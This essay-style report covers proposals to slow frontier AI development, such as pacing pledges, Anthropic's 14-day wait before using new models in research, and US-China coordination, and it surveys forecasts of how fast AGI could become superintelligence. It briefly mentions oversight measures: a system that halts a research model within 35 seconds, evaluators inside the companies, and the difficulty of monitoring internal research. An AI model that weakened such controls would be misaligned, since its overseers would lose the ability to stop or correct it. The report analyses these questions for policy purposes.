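In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. He links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Another open letter, in 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks that made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI.

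He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

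None of these people is calling for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in one respect by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A strict limit could stop the transition before AI became far more capable than human organisations, although OpenAI wants to relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve.

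Such a limit requires a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at values of 0.68 to 0.70, but he cannot say which ones.

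Companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and training after the first phase can make a model more capable without improving its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. A ceiling on each model also wouldn't limit the number of copies. If superintelligence can come from millions of human-level systems working together, a company could reach it without any model exceeding the ceiling.

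### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic has introduced a rule that directly delays the feedback loop. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that could require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

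This lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose that getting from digital AGI to superintelligence takes eight generations of models at three months each, and that each generation needs the help of the one before. The transition would take two years without a wait. The table shows how much longer it would take with one, and how many generations could fit into a year if training took no time at all:

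| Wait after each model | Time added over eight generations | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 months | 26 |
| 60 days | About 16 months | 6 |
| 90 days | About 2 years | 4 |

On these assumptions, the legal wait would provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research while its successor waited. A company might also improve a model through many small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. But the wait would limit progress more as the loop sped up, because its length would stay fixed.

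A speed limit on self-improvement would have less effect on progress that doesn't come from AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If he is right, such a limit would barely have slowed OpenAI this year, though it could matter much more once AI does most of the research.

### Rivals who might not stop

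A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI likewise says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. November's flagship releases came only two months after the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed a slower pace.

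Shared rules would remove much of this disadvantage, but companies can't easily make them on their own. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down together with its rivals, though agreement may be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the government to permit some kinds of coordination.

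The US government has shown little interest in a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but the agreement doesn't require either to slow down.

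Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from ZeroHedge. If he is right, American companies that slowed down by a year or two on their own could lose the whole lead. Amodei hopes to avoid this by restricting China's access to advanced chips and American models. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier forward itself rather than just catch up.

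The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled such a race mathematically. Each side weighs the advantage of winning against the cost of losing control of AI. Depending on these values and the gap between the two sides, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth case, the leader pauses while the other side races to catch up. This last case ends when the side behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when the supply of chips shrinks. This suggests that evidence of danger could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, at least if the model describes the two governments' motives correctly.

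An agreement would also need a way to detect violations. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. AI research is also hard to monitor from a distance, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would both have to let them in.

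But political opposition to fast AI development is growing in the United States. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are building. The administration's refusal may therefore not last through a takeoff.

### Why research inside a company is harder to slow

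Safety tests before release mainly delay customers' access to a model. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the public waited nearly two months for a replacement, but that decision alone didn't stop researchers from working on the next model. Amodei favors giving the authorities power to block the release of a dangerous model, but a company barred from selling a model could still use it to help build a better one. A long ban on sales would eventually leave the company less money for new chips.

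Local opposition works more slowly still. Developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 after people nearby objected. Cancellations affect researchers only when the chips they expected fail to arrive. Companies can often move a project elsewhere, and the number of cancelled projects doesn't show how much computing power was lost. Opposition on this scale could matter over a transition of several years, but it would do little to stop one that ran mostly on existing chips.

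Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say that their unreleased models surpass every public one in mathematics, science and AI research, but are harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the options under discussion include keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of still more advanced ones. Only stopping training would directly interrupt the feedback loop. Anthropic itself says that keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure, which increases the risk.

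Both companies have adopted some rules for internal use. OpenAI requires evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and it has built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Anthropic has its 14-day wait and assesses the risks before more powerful training runs. The companies decide for themselves whether they have met these standards. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait, though such research might also make the next model more capable, as a better method for checking a model's reasoning might.

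Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to trust, and Anthropic has started to work with them. But Zvi writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, encourages similar oversight but is voluntary.

Existing laws do little to slow internal research. The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. But a company doesn't need the state's approval to continue, and Zvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't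 satisfy on paper. Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring an assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Congress has not passed it, and a takeoff of a year or two could be well under way before a new regulator had enough staff to enforce it.

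## How long do forecasters expect the transition to take?

Most forecasts about advanced AI give a date for its arrival. Far fewer estimate how long the transition from AGI to superintelligence would take, and those few use different start and end points. Many also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a long pause or a legally required wait between models would make the transition longer than they estimate.

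### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, well under a year later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the team described it as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario" and said that he and others on the team expected slower progress.

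In December 2025 the group introduced a more detailed simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines its main milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate all AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
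| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and a median professional |

Digital AGI only has to match capable humans, so it would probably come after the Automated Coder but before Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence therefore includes some progress made before digital AGI. However, the model defines superintelligence by comparison with individuals, so reaching DeepMind's standard, which uses large groups of experts, could take longer.

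In the later stages, the speed of the simulated takeoff depends mostly on research taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. Better coding adds little by then, because computing power limits the experiments. In some runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher leads to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

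With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the simulation gives a 26 per cent chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 per cent in under three years. Lifland's own odds are 30 and 60 per cent. He thinks the model underestimates the speed because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with huge AI staffs could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much on when the takeoff will start, and trusts it even less on how fast it will be.

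Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their simulated takeoff somewhat slower in August 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can use better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead then used explicit guesses to adjust the length of the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in both directions. He gave each run a 25 per cent chance of having a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays. He also gave each run a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because automated chip research should make very long takeoffs unlikely.

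### Other estimates

In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work, so it could come years after digital AGI. The median respondent also thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion, presented in the survey, was broadly correct.

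The shortest estimate comes from a simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used in November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). It puts superintelligence about a year away if software progress can accelerate without more chips. The longest estimate comes from the essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, which attributes the delay to slow learning.

| Forecast | From | To | Median | Range or odds | Date | Method |
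|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Not given; under 1 year in the scenario | Not given | April 2025 | Scenario |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | December 2025 | Simulation |
| Lifland's own view | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 1 to 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | December 2025 | Simulation and judgement |
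| Davidson's simple model | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Only if software progress accelerates by itself | November 2026 | Calculation |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines vastly better at all professions | Not given | 60% within 30 years | 2022 | Survey |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | AI that improves AI | Superintelligence | Not given | About 20 years in the worst case | August 2026 | Argument |

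Averaging these figures would be misleading, because Davidson's figure of a year is conditional on something sceptics doubt, and the 30 years came from the survey's question, not from respondents' answers. Wording also greatly affects the results of such surveys. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, the median date for AGI was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

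### Why forecasts shortened in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed many forecasters' minds. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had estimated a less than 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November, even in their most aggressive simulation.

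The November update gives forecasts from six people, all of whom now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. A forecaster who gives it 50 per cent must think that if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, AI has at least an even chance of matching top experts in virtually every other field by the end of that year. That would be a very quick transition, although it stops short of superintelligence.

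The authors tried several methods:

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
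| Trend in productivity as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The February date is the least convincing. The authors got it by keeping only the few model runs that matched METR's estimate. This works if the model is sound and its usual settings were too cautious. But the model made that estimate very unlikely, which may instead mean that the model is wrong, and the authors couldn't settle on an explanation. When they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the date moved later.

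Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also asked for far more and better evidence. The article reports that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

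In METR's 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times faster by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, one company has already achieved much of that speed-up, and 8 per cent now looks too low. METR's estimate also surprised specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to thezvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. But the estimate covers a single company, and a threefold speed-up is at the very top of its range.

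In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In October, according to *2027* by therandomarchivist, he moved his most likely year for full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. Clark had doubted that AI would learn which experiments were worth running, but a new benchmark called TasteVal reassured him. AI's performance was doubling about every three months when measured by the computing power that experiments need, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Those rates amount to a 16-fold and a 1.8-fold improvement over a year. Even if Clark is right about the date, the successor might be only slightly better than the AI that built it.

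### The case against superintelligence in 2027

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long transition usually accept that AI may take over AI research. They doubt that such an AI could quickly master fields where data is scarce and success is hard to judge, which METR didn't study. I think forecasters are unlikely to reach agreement on that question through evidence about coding, because no amount of it would settle the matter.

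Tadepalli also thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as the old trend implies, a model by Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times faster progress with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that would explain about a third of a doubling in the pace of progress.

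His other target is the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Even a sevenfold gain, he calculates, would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. On his assumptions, making researchers seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many. OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which by the same reasoning implies a gain of only about 1.3-fold:

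√(1 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 7

√(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.3

OpenAI's question is better than a poll about multiples because respondents have to think about what they would give up. However, it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and the answers come from a different company.

Ramez Naam bases his doubts on the length of the tasks that AI completes at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps growing, forecasts based on benchmarks will turn out to be too early.

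### The case for decades

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they expect the effects on the economy to take decades. Similarly, factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors made large gains only decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

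Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change the world, and that people have gained it mainly through better tools rather than better brains. They would therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. DeepMind's definition instead uses a comparison with imaginary experts who have only the technology of 2010, so a system could meet it even if people with modern tools still kept up with that system.

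Slow adoption by itself wouldn't prevent a quick takeoff inside an AI company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) estimates that the AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets even if progress stopped today. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research before hospitals and banks reorganise. Adoption matters to the takeoff if the company needs customers' money or new factories to continue that research.

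The argument for a takeoff over decades therefore depends on a second bottleneck. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a version in which a shortage of computing power keeps AI from improving itself quickly, while regulation and slow construction keep it from automating chip factories. AI would then get a little better, automate a little more of the economy, and use the proceeds to improve further.

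*AI 2027* replies that better researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of recent progress has come from algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times faster on a fixed stock of chips, AI as a whole would improve five times faster, and a decade of progress would take two years. The two sides dispute whether algorithms could improve that fast on the same chips. If a compute bottleneck capped the algorithmic speed-up at 5.7-fold, as it does when ρ is −0.4, a decade of progress would take three and a half years. The transition would take decades only if the bottleneck were much tighter, returns to research fell quickly, or skills didn't carry over from AI research to other work.

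### How have the forecasters done?

No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters can only be judged on their predictions about events that come before it. The AI Futures Project has publicly graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February 2026 the project estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, Observer reports. By August its estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI agents would do well at coding and research. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

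Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029 in the group's December 2025 model and mid-2028 a few months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027. Lifland's median moved from mid-2032 to January 2030 over the same eight months. When the group built the December model, it had moved its dates three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. The uncertainty about the model is therefore at least as large as the difference between a quick transition and a fairly slow one.

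In August, the speed-up of research was further behind *AI 2027* than most of the group's other measures. By November, after METR's report, the authors thought a closely related measure was five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably improved quickly in between, but such a large reversal in under three months also shows how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up before METR's work inside Anthropic.

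Older forecasts of AGI have been both too early and too late. Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050, and Davidson's model gave 2040 a few years later. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
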